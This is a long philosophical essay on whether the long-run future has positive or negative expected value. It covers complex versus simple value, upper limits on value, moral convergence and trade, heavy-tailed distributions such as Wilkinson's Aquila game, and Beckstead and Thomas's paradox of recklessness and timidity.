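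In his reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni worries that equal effort toward each may produce less good than bad. Great value may be complex, requiring many conditions at once, perhaps including happiness, freedom, understanding and variety. Great disvalue may need only one, since a life of constant agony is terrible whatever else it contains.

Suppose a very good outcome requires five independent conditions, and agents who aim at it have an even chance of securing each one. They secure all five about 3% of the time. Agents who aim at a very bad outcome need only one such condition, so they succeed half the time. In the worked example, the expected value from altruists then falls from 20 to about 0.6, and the expected disvalue from sadists falls from 1 to 0.5. Side effects still subtract 0.98, so the total is about −0.9, even though altruists control twenty times as many resources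 as sadists.

The total also depends on how often altruists succeed. Suppose that disvaluable optimisers never fail, and that resources aimed at the good yield either the full 1,000 or nothing. If a share *h* of those resources yields the full 1,000, the total is 20*h* − 1 − 0.98, which is positive when *h* is above about 10%. Giving suffering extra weight raises this threshold. MacAskill estimates that, given our uncertainty about ethics, bads such as suffering should count for roughly four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. If we apply this weight to harmful side effects as well as to deliberate harm, *h* would have to be above about 40% at a weight of four, and about 99% at a weight of ten.

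The contrast between complex value and simple disvalue may be too sharp. The worst futures also need several things to coincide, including vast numbers of minds, intense suffering and nobody able to stop it. And altruists would not leave the conditions for the best futures to chance. If they can see that a condition is missing, they can supply it, so they are at serious risk of failing only when they don't know that the condition matters.

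### Good futures and optimal ones

Harling's *Good v. Optimal Futures* distinguishes good futures from optimal ones, which optimists often conflate. A galaxy of happy biological humans would be good, but it would fall far short of an optimal future, in which the same resources produced as much value as they could. Evidence that people will mostly be free and happy supports the view that the future will be good, but it is only weak evidence about whether the future will be optimal.

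In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how hard it is to reach a "mostly great" future. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1, and they value other futures by comparing them with gambles between the two. For example, a future is worth 0.4 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 40% chance of a best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. A future is mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5. A common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people might count as mostly great, since few of us would prefer a coin toss between extinction and a best feasible future.

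They nevertheless argue that such a society could have lost most of its potential value without anyone noticing. Its people might own digital minds as people own software today. Those minds need not suffer, but they could be much worse off than they might have been. But if digital minds could instead vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon control society, which would be a disaster if there is something distinctively valuable about human values.

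Theories of wellbeing would also start to conflict. At present, hedonists, people who value satisfying preferences, and people who value objective goods such as knowledge and friendship can all recommend health, money and education. A civilisation that designs minds from scratch has to choose between the theories. If it builds machines that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow, a believer in objective goods will think it has wasted nearly everything, and a hedonist may think the same if it builds rich lives of striving and achievement instead.

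A society may also stay too small, because growth doesn't benefit its existing members and they may never ask for it. It might fill the universe with copies of one ideal life when variety matters, or ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the world is already a catastrophe according to many moral outlooks. Environmentalists point to extinct species, socialists to inequality, and opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. These outlooks contradict each other, so the world can't have all the flaws they imply. But whichever outlook is right, it seems normal for the world to have severe flaws that most people overlook.

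### Value as a product of factors

One flaw can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of its scores on different aspects. A footnote in MacAskill's series gives six scores between 0 and 1 (0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87). Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because of the 0.03.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a model in which a future's value is the product of independent scores, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average future has a value of 1/32, or about 0.03, and three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034. A best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of about 0.64. The average future is therefore about 5% as good as a best feasible one, and only about 0.6% of futures are at least half as good as a best feasible one.

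These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A society that answers one hard moral question correctly is probably better than average at answering others. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the average value would be 1/6, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The truth presumably lies between full independence and this perfect correlation.

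The model also gives only limited support to the claim that extremes dominate expected value. With five independent scores, the best 1% of futures contain about 12% of expected value, and roughly the best 10% contain half. Near-best futures are rare in this model, but they would hold most of the value only if some factor varied by many orders of magnitude, as the number of settled galaxies or the yield per unit of resources might. Because the model multiplies positive scores, no future in it has negative value, so it treats a failed attempt at a good future as wasted potential rather than harm.

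### Linear and diminishing value

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures would be very unlikely, say below 1%, unless people tried more seriously than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view "easygoing" if it implies that such futures are common.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can yield twice the value. Few futures then come close to the best possible one, for two reasons. First, a civilisation has to use most of the resources within reach, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at 20 billion galaxies. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Second, the civilisation has to use those resources for almost exactly the right thing, because a few uses are probably far better than all the others.

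Their evidence for this last claim comes partly from reports of extreme experiences, which they suspect are exaggerated. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. The evidence also includes a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has yet built, but uncertainty strengthens the case. Even a modest chance that the best use of resources is a million times better than a typical one makes the expected gap enormous.

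The optimist's premise 2 therefore also creates a problem for the optimist's argument. The extremes can dominate the total because optimised resources yield far more value than ordinary ones, but the same gap means that an altruist who builds something slightly wrong may lose nearly all the value.

Value might instead have diminishing returns. If it grew with the square root of resources, altruists with 2% of the universe would get 14% of the value they could get from all of it. If it grew with the logarithm of the number of star systems, they would get more than 90%. But if disvalue has diminishing returns in the same way, the altruists' advantage shrinks. If twenty times as many resources went to producing value as to producing disvalue, there would be only about 4.5 times as much value as disvalue on the square-root view, and only about 7% more on the logarithmic one. Moorhouse and MacAskill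 set these views aside because such views share most of the problems of views with an upper limit on value, and can still imply that a tiny chance of enormous value is better than a guaranteed paradise.

### Upper limits on value

A view on which value has an upper limit can avoid risking a common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something better, depending on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the universe as a whole, it makes very little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that it contains many other civilisations, and humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total value. Any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so the value of human choices would still be nearly linear.

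A limit on value makes a wide range of futures nearly as good as the best only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for us to approach. Such a view can rank one prospect above another even though the second has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value in the universe, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Those who accept this implication must also decide how to combine good and bad. They can subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to the result, or apply separate limits to good and bad and then add the results.

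The two methods give very different results. Suppose that *x* star systems devoted to good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. One system, about the size of a common-sense utopia, is then worth 0.5. Suppose also that a civilisation devotes all 10²² star systems within its reach to good, except for a few that contain equally intense bads. The last column assumes that the value of good has a limit, while each bad system counts as −1.

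| Star systems devoted to bad | Limit applied after subtracting | Separate limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −9 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 | −999 |

With separate limits on the value of goods and bads, one bad system in 10²² is enough to halve the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore count these views as fussy too, though in this case the requirement is that the future contain almost nothing bad.

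This undermines the core of the optimistic argument. In the worked example, 2% of these star systems would serve good ends and 0.1% would serve bad ones. Both amounts are so large that good and bad would cancel almost exactly if each had a separate limit. If only good had a limit, the total would be hugely negative. Giving altruists a thousand times as many resources as sadists, instead of twenty times, would not help, because good would already be close to its limit.

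A limit on good alone is also easier to defend than a limit on both good and bad. If bads had a limit too, then in a world close to that limit, a small amount of good could outweigh any amount of further torture, which seems clearly wrong. But if only good has a limit, the value of possible futures has an upper bound and no lower bound, so a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

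Subtracting bads from goods first gives an easygoing view, but it has a strange consequence. A future with a million galaxies of bads, and just enough good elsewhere to balance them, would be worth no more than extinction. Yet adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great.

### Uncertainty between these views

Someone who is unsure which view is right has to decide how much weight to give each. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three equally plausible views: one with no limits on how good or bad a future can be, one with limits on both, and one with a limit only on how good it can be. They compare a safe option with a gamble. The safe option gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The gamble gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

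In the illustration, the worst future is worth −10,000 on the view that limits only good, where the best is worth 1. If the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views, and the dystopia is the worst future, the safe option scores about 0.5 and the gamble about −333. If instead the worst future is equally bad on the view with no limits and the view that limits only good, the best future is worth 10,000 on the view with no limits. The gamble then scores about 1,670 and the safe option about 170.

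The two authors find the first assumption implausible. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone who made that assumption would have had to give the view with no limits less than a billionth of its former weight. They draw no firm conclusion but think linear views should probably count for more than limited ones, at least in choices between futures better than extinction.

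### Whether people would agree on what is best

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. As *Convergence and Compromise* points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for the shapes that work. Forethought asks whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would work out what is best and want to bring it about.

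To reach a best outcome that is unfamiliar, people have to want whatever is best and change their plans when they find out what it is. This motive is unusual. A person who wants to help the poor, and happens to believe that this is best, may carry on doing so after learning that something else is better.

Moral progress gives some reason for hope, but Forethought notes that liberal values may have spread by historical accident, because they suited industrial economies, or because trading nations had reasons to conform. None of these causes is guaranteed to operate in the far future. Many past victims of injustice also gained their rights by protesting and striking, which is impossible for chickens and for people who will never exist because nobody chose to create them.

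People may also agree now because none of them has reflected much. Their views could diverge with more reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which might bring people's views closer together. But people might choose advisers who take their existing beliefs for granted, as politicians do now, or they might ignore the advice. For example, someone who suspected that a million years of reflection would persuade her not to favour her partner over strangers would probably still buy her partner a birthday present.

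Growing wealth could also help, because a person soon runs out of things to want for herself, while there is always more good to do, so even a weak altruist who owned a galaxy might give most of it away. But some selfish desires have no such limit, such as the desire for more copies of oneself or more monuments than a rival. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. They reinvest most of their income, though, and a footnote in MacAskill's series suggests that giving may be 20–50% of what they spend.

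The main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of ethics. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so alien to us that people who learn them feel no desire to act on them, or people may avoid learning them. If there are none, there is no reason to expect people who reflect from different starting points to reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

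This is a strong argument against near-unanimity, but the sign of the total doesn't depend on near-unanimity. In the worked example, altruists could split into ten equal factions, each finding the others' projects worthless. If one faction was right, about 10% of the resources aimed at the good would achieve it, just enough to break even.

### What trade could secure

Forethought thinks we are most likely to reach a mostly great future if some people find the right view and trade with everyone else. A rich collector with a tiny share of the world's wealth can buy most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Similarly, people with ordinary values might keep the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to a small group of total utilitarians, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

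Sometimes the same resources can serve two groups' different values. Hedonists and people who mainly value wisdom might create minds that are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group controls half the universe and considers such minds 80% as good as its own ideal. If they cooperate to fill the universe with these minds, each group gets 80% of the value it could get from the whole universe, instead of the 50% it would get by pursuing its own ideal in its half. If each group considers the minds only 10% as good as its ideal, both do better by dividing the universe.

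Forethought expects the second case to be typical when both sides have linear views, because each wants as many resources as possible for its own very specific purpose. Similar values do not necessarily help. For example, two people who care about worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

How much supporters of the right view could achieve would then depend mostly on how much they owned to begin with. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists' share of the people with linear preferences would be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of this group, and they would still have to agree on the right kind of altruism.

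Agents who can bargain can also make threats, and some may carry them out. If failed threats led agents to spend 1% of all resources on producing the worst outcomes, the future would lose only two percentage points of the best possible value if good and bad are weighed equally, but its total value would be negative if bads count a hundred times as heavily. The next table gives Forethought's judgments about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, first if agents use a small but significant share of resources to carry out threats, and then if society can prevent this.

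| If the right view is | With some threats carried out | With such threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, subtracting first, with bads weighing little more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Limited, subtracting first, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | More likely |
| Limited, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps negative | More likely |
| Linear, with bads weighing little more than goods | Uncertain | Doubtful unless rival views can share resources |
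| Linear, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Doubtful unless rival views can share resources |

The last column's entry for separate limits seems too optimistic. On such a view, one bad star system in 10²² is enough to spoil the future, so society would also have to prevent nearly all cruelty, punishment and neglect, whether or not they resulted from threats.

Trade can fail for political reasons too. If a few people hold all the power, the right view may have no supporters among them. If a majority decides everything, it may ban something that only a minority recognises as valuable. Agreement may also be harder to reach later. People who are still fairly poor can satisfy most of their wishes with few resources, so they might agree to leave distant galaxies to others, but once they are very rich, they may want those galaxies for themselves.

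### MacAskill's revised estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. Arguments about convergence and trade later persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%. After studying them more closely, he lowered it slightly, to 5–10% as of August 2025. The idea that the best futures are a narrow target had suggested a figure close to zero. He came to think that a minority with the right values might achieve a good part of the best future's value, although threats, concentrated power and poor decision-making processes could prevent it.

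The estimate is a personal judgment and isn't derived from a model. It is an average, so it could describe a future that is certain to be 7% as good as the best, or a 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing. In the worked example, the total of 18.0 is 1.8% of the 1,000 that a fully optimised future would yield. To reach 5–10%, altruists in that example would have to put about 5–10% of all resources to the best use instead of 2%.

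Forethought also asks which possibilities matter most for someone deciding what to do. Perhaps hardly anyone's values would converge, even in good conditions, or humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, or a fair share of humans, aliens and AI systems would all converge. The second possibility seems less plausible than people often assume, because shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one very specific goal. Something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments for the right view, would have to lead people to that goal, and it should lead other minds there too.

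If values hardly converge at all, seeking power might be the best way to promote one's own values, but the gain would be tiny. Suppose that someone has a billionth of all power, and that the future is on course to be a hundred-millionth as good, by her standards, as it would be if she had all of it. Multiplying her power by a hundred would raise that fraction to only about a millionth. If values converge widely and a surviving civilisation can expect to achieve 10% of the best possible value, she can add as much by raising the probability of survival by one in 100,000. Forethought thinks a lifetime's work can do more than that, and concludes that we should act mainly as though wide convergence is possible.

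Wide convergence could also supply most of the expected value. To illustrate with invented numbers, if it had a 10% chance of happening and led to half of the best possible value, it would contribute 5% of that best value to the average. If the remaining 90% of futures were each worth a thousandth of the best, they would add less than 0.1%. The example is not evidence that wide convergence is likely.

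### Whether simple goods are easier to reach

A hedonist can reply that the best future is simple. If only pleasure matters, anyone who wants to create value can produce as much pleasure as possible, without having to combine it with freedom, wisdom and variety. Value and disvalue would then be equally simple, and DiGiovanni's asymmetry would disappear.

The reply is most convincing if anyone who has a good experience tends to recognise that it is good. Even selfish people would then discover and seek out the same experiences. Forethought sees some merit in this but warns against relying on it. The very best experiences might also require a mind so unlike ours that no human could have them and remain the same person. Self-interest would then give nobody a reason to create them.

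If we cannot tell how valuable an experience is by having it, pleasure is a less definite target than it sounds. A footnote in MacAskill's series quotes Derek Parfit's remark that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving a problem have no distinctive quality in common. We could define pleasure as whatever a mind is drawn to, but people value some things they are not otherwise drawn to, such as hard exercise, and addicts crave things they do not value.

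The reply also works on some non-hedonistic views. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences of any kind, a designer can create minds that are very easy to satisfy. If value has a low upper limit and we subtract bads before applying the limit, a civilisation can make up for inefficient happiness by producing more of it. The reply fails if the best lives need autonomy, real achievement or variety as well as pleasure, because a universe of identical blissful minds would then lack most of what matters.

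A hedonist can also point out that the total can be positive even if the future falls far short of "mostly great". If altruists created minds a tenth as happy per unit of resources as the best possible ones, the worked example would still roughly break even. Designers who study happiness carefully may achieve this, but a civilisation that only made ordinary minds content could fall well below a tenth. Sadists could likewise miss the worst experiences, since the most intense pain may be as hard to discover as the most intense pleasure. If both sides reached only 1% of the possible yield, side effects would make the total negative, as they did earlier when the optimised yields fell to 10.

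## What happens to expected value when the tails are very heavy

All the totals so far came from multiplying finite values by their probabilities and adding the results. This works for a short list of outcomes. But if there is no limit on how good or bad the future could be, and probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes become more extreme, the sum has no definite value. The long-run future would then have no expected value, even though every possible future has a finite value.

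### Sums that depend on their order

In the Pasadena game, invented by the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and −2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is even. The probability of needing *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the contributions to expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In that order, they add up to about 0.69. If we instead take five negative terms after each positive one, the same contributions add up to about −0.11, and other orders can give any total.

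The long-run future could have the same problem. Suppose the probability density of a future with value *x* is 20*c*/*x*² for values above 1 and *c*/*x*² for values below −1, so that the good tail is 20 times as thick as the bad one. If *c* = 0.001, the future has a 2% chance of a value above 1 and a 0.1% chance of a value below −1, which match the shares of resources in the earlier example.

To find what the good tail contributes up to some cut-off *T*, we multiply each value by its density and integrate:

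∫ *x* × 20*c*/*x*² d*x* = 20*c* ln *T*, with the integral running from 1 to *T*

This grows without limit as *T* grows. If we cut off the bad tail at *T*ᵏ, it contributes −*c* ln(*T*ᵏ), or −*kc* ln *T*. The two tails together come to

*c*(20 − *k*) ln *T*

| Cut-off for the bad tail | Total if *T* = 10⁶ | Total if *T* = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| *T*¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| *T*²⁰ | 0 | 0 |
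| *T*³⁰ | −0.14 | −0.28 |

As *T* grows, each of these procedures eventually includes every possible outcome, but the total goes to plus infinity if *k* is below 20 and to minus infinity if *k* is above 20. A greater chance of good outcomes therefore does not determine the sign by itself. Making the good tail a thousand times as thick as the bad one would only raise the critical value of *k* to 1,000. Giving suffering extra weight lowers the critical value. At an exchange rate of 5, the bad tail contributes five times as much, so the critical value falls from 20 to 4.

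An optimist can object that the negative totals come from an odd procedure. With *T* = 10⁶ and *k* = 30, we ignore good futures worth more than a million but count bad ones all the way down to −10¹⁸⁰. If we cut both tails at the same distance from zero, the total is always positive. This is reasonable, but it relies on a principle outside expected value theory, and it helps the optimist only if the two tails fall at the same rate. If the density of the bad tail fell as 1/*x*¹·⁹ instead of 1/*x*², the total would turn negative once the shared cut-off passed about 4 × 10¹⁹. We can't estimate the tails of the long-run future precisely enough to tell these two rates apart.

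### Why the future might have such tails

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution with no expected value. He starts from three moral claims, all of which the four-premise argument for optimism also relies on. The first two, Impartiality and Additivity, together amount to premise 1. The third is expected value theory, the view that the best options are those with the highest expected moral value.

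A quick argument for Wilkinson's view is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with moral stakes. Any nonzero probability of this would leave the whole future without an expected value. Wilkinson does not rely on this argument, because we may know that nobody will ever play such a game.

His main argument concerns a time so distant that we have no specific evidence about what happens after it. If life survives until then, it may live in many clusters, such as groups of galaxies, which the expansion of the universe has carried too far apart to affect each other. Each year, each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another. The more clusters there are, the less likely separate disasters are to destroy them all. The total value is roughly proportional to the clusters' combined lifetimes, and is positive or negative depending on whether the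 average life is good or bad.

Mathematicians call this a birth-and-death process. Its distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one that has the same key properties, which he calls the Aquila game. As *The Unexpected Value of the Future* defines it, the density of value *v* is

*p*(*v*) = *a*/(*b* + |*v*|√|*v*|), where *a* and *b* are positive constants

These tails fall even more slowly than 1/*x*², so the sign of the expected value is more sensitive to where we cut them off. If the good tail is 20 times as thick as the bad one, its contribution up to *T* grows as 20√*T*, while the bad tail's grows as √*T*. The bad tail therefore cancels the good one if we cut the bad tail off at 400*T*, compared with *T*²⁰ for the 1/*x*² tails.

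Wilkinson calls the model very speculative. Its tails take exactly this form only if clusters die out and found new ones at the same rate. If the death rate is higher by a margin *d*, a cluster and its descendants last for a total of 1/*d* years on average, which is finite. If the founding rate is higher, the clusters may never die out, and the future could have infinite value, a possibility that Wilkinson sets aside. Uncertainty about the rates has a similar effect to an exact balance, which sounds like a coincidence. If every margin between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the average of 1/*d* is infinite, because the smallest margins contribute so much.

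Wilkinson accepts the more familiar objection that good and bad futures are not equally likely. He thinks future civilisations are more likely to try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and that they will succeed more often than chance. But this version of the intention asymmetry only thickens the good tail, and the sum remains undefined.

### Whether finite resources rescue the sum

The natural reply is that reachable resources are finite. The accelerating expansion of the universe that isolates Wilkinson's clusters also puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If the galaxies within reach can supply only a finite amount of usable energy, there is a limit on how much hedonium or dolorium anyone can make, and the expected value exists.

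The limits on how good and how bad the future could be would probably be similar, since good and bad outcomes use the same resources. In the 1/*x*² example, similar limits make the total safely positive. With *T* = 10³⁰, letting the bad tail extend a million times as far as the good one lowers the total by only about 1%.

Wilkinson responds that we don't know that growth has a limit. Some physicists take seriously the idea that an advanced civilisation could create new "baby universes" and perhaps settle them. Even a very small credence in unlimited growth causes the problem. If we give the heavy-tailed model a probability *q*, the two tails contribute *qc*(20 − *k*) ln *T*, and everything else adds a finite amount. If *q* is smaller, the tails still dominate, but only further out.

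However, giving some credence to unbounded possibilities does not by itself make the expected value undefined. If the density in both tails fell as 1/*x*³, futures beyond any given limit would have some probability, but the expected value would still exist. Wilkinson makes a related point about the Pasadena game, that we can refuse to rule out any outcome without taking every probability distribution over outcomes seriously. His conclusion therefore depends on giving some credence to a model in which probabilities fall slowly, such as the cluster model. Someone could claim to know that every such model is false, but cosmology seems too unsettled to support that claim.

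### Comparing options without an expected value

If Wilkinson is right, expected value theory cannot rank any of the options we ever have. Someone choosing between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast faces the same distribution over the long-run future either way, but the theory does not imply that the two choices are equally good. It also does not imply that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or that it is better to make future lives more likely to go well. Wilkinson considers this absurd, so he looks for a stronger theory that agrees with expected value theory wherever expected values exist.

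One candidate values a gamble at the average result of playing it many times. This works for the Pasadena game, but in the Aquila game the average never converges. Another candidate, Relative Expectation Theory, compares two options by taking the difference between their outcomes at each percentile, such as median against median, and averaging those differences. If saving a child adds the same amount of value to every outcome, the average difference is that amount, so saving the child is better. But the method fails when an action changes the probability of extinction, which is the case that matters most here.

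Wilkinson proposes Invariant Value Theory. We ignore the best and worst outcomes, up to the same small probability ε at each end, and calculate the expected value of the rest. We then let ε shrink towards zero. If the result approaches a limit, that limit is the option's invariant value. The symmetric Aquila game has an invariant value of 0 because its two sides cancel for every ε. For harder comparisons, we match two options' outcomes by rank, take the differences, and trim those in the same way.

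With this extension, reducing extinction risk is good if the good tail is thicker, bad if the bad tail is thicker, and neutral if the two match. The dispute about whether the future's value is positive or negative therefore continues as a dispute about which tail is thicker. In the 1/*x*² example, the extension implies that reducing extinction risk is good.

The order of summing may still seem arbitrary. We could start at the 33rd percentile instead of the median and move outwards twice as fast towards the best outcomes as towards the worst. Wilkinson answers that when a distribution is symmetric about some value, only his order consistently assigns it exactly that value. This is a good reason to adopt his order, at least for people who are neutral about risk.

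More seriously, the theory violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when we mix each of them with the same third option in the same proportions. Wilkinson points to a proof that any theory that satisfies Independence here must give up some other very plausible condition.

The theory also has a consequence that Wilkinson finds surprising. If the good tail is thicker, any increase in the probability of survival is better than any finite improvement to the present. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁰⁰ would be better than ending poverty today. If the bad tail is thicker, no finite benefit could compensate for that reduction in risk. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this consequence.

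### Recklessness and timidity

Tiny probabilities can cause problems even when every expected value exists. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and only slightly increases the risk, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the probability that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

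A *reckless* theory of value recommends making every trade in a series like this one. It implies that for any prize, however good, and any probability, however small, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the first prize for certain. A *timid* theory implies that at least one such trade is not worth making, however much the devil increases the new prize. The only alternative to these two kinds of theory is to give up transitivity. Mogensen could not take that option seriously, and Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept it either.

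Expected value theory is reckless if value has no upper limit, because a 1-in-*n* chance of something more than *n* times as good is always worth taking. Arguments that the best futures dominate often use this reasoning. A timid person would refuse trades like the one-in-a-trillion gamble in *Good v. Optimal Futures*.

The same choice arises for bad outcomes. A negatively reckless person would choose a certain 1,000 years of misery over a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vastly longer period of misery. Once the possible suffering is bad enough, a negatively timid person would accept any increase in it in return for a slightly lower chance that it happens.

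The working-paper version of *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) illustrates negative timidity with two options that depend on a coin toss. In the first, 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has an enjoyable day on tails. In the second, 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year on heads, and the one person has two enjoyable days on tails. If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people is already close to the limit of badness, the second option is better, because the extra enjoyable day counts for more than all the extra suffering.

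They understandably find negative timidity even less plausible than timidity about good outcomes. But if someone is timid only about good outcomes, the good tail in the 1/*x*² example contributes a finite amount and the bad tail an infinite negative amount, so the expected value is minus infinity, however thick the good tail is.

### The price of each

Timidity seems less like ordinary caution when we change the gamble gradually. Beckstead and Thomas begin with a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and saves 1,000 lives if it is. An improved machine would save 10,000 lives if switched on, but 1% of the time it would malfunction and save only 999. This machine is surely better. The next one saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions, and is better again. After 1,000 such steps, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who accepts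 every step cannot also hold the timid view that the fall from 10% to 9.9% outweighs any increase in the number of lives saved.

A timid person's choices can also depend on events that nobody can influence. If value has an upper limit and life in remote galaxies has already brought the universe close to that limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost no value.

Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite and the game is better than any finite prize. But every prize in the game is finite, so whatever the player won, she would want to give it back for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces gambles like this,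 unless it violates the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Given similar assumptions, reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they reason recklessly, they will probably spend nearly all their resources searching in vain for a way to achieve infinite value. Altruists like these would not produce the best finite futures even if they had the power and knowledge to.

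We might hope to avoid the worst of this by distrusting our estimates of tiny probabilities. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, tests this idea in a dialogue about a mugger who offers Pascal an immense reward for his wallet. Pascal thinks that half of such muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and the other half 10⁻²⁰, but he cannot tell which kind he has met. He should therefore use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

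This halves the value of an offer he would have judged more probable, but makes an offer he would have judged less probable about 5,000 times as valuable. In Russell's more realistic models, too, the correction is always by a finite factor, so a large enough offer is still the better choice. Modesty about our estimates may make particular long shots less attractive, but it does not make a reckless theory timid.

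### What caution does to the tails

Upper and lower limits on value would make every expected value finite. Risk aversion can have a similar effect without limiting value itself, because expected utility theory allows the *utility* of an outcome, meaning its weight in decisions, to grow more slowly than its value.

In the 1/*x*² example, we could set utility equal to √*v* for good outcomes and −√|*v*| for bad ones. The good tail then contributes 0.04 and the bad tail −0.002, so expected utility is finite. It also depends much less on extreme outcomes. Futures worth more than 100 supply only a tenth of the good tail's contribution, and an average utility of about −0.04 in ordinary futures would cancel the combined contribution of both tails. Whether the extremes dominate therefore depends on our attitude to risk as well as on how good or bad futures can get.

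A square-root utility function does not give the Aquila game an expected utility, because the game's tails are too heavy. A fourth-root function would, but it too would fail if the tails were heavy enough. Only a utility function with both an upper and a lower limit gives every possible distribution an expected utility, and such a function is timid about both good and bad outcomes.

These functions also make us averse to risk when outcomes are good but attracted to it when they are bad. For example, we would prefer an even chance of ten billion tortured lives or none to the certainty of five billion. Most people who call themselves cautious would prefer the opposite. But if we are averse to risk among bad outcomes too, each further unit of badness counts at least as much as the one before. The bad tail's contribution is then still infinite, while the good tail's may be finite, so the total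 can change from undefined to infinitely negative.

Another form of caution is to ignore tiny probabilities. The simplest rule disregards every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but we can describe any outcome in such detail that each version of it falls below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore propose *tail discounting*, which ignores the best and worst outcomes up to a fixed probability at each end, except to break ties. Tail discounting resembles Wilkinson's trimming, but the ignored probability does not shrink to zero.

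In the 1/*x*² example, the choice of threshold largely determines the result. With a threshold of 0.1%, we ignore the entire bad tail but only those good futures worth more than 20, and the rest of the good tail contributes about +0.06. With a threshold of 2%, we ignore both tails, and ordinary futures determine the sign. Someone worried about rare but terrible futures will suspect that the lower threshold was chosen to favor the optimist. Any threshold also has the odd implication that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives just below it is no better than a chance of creating a single happy life just above it.

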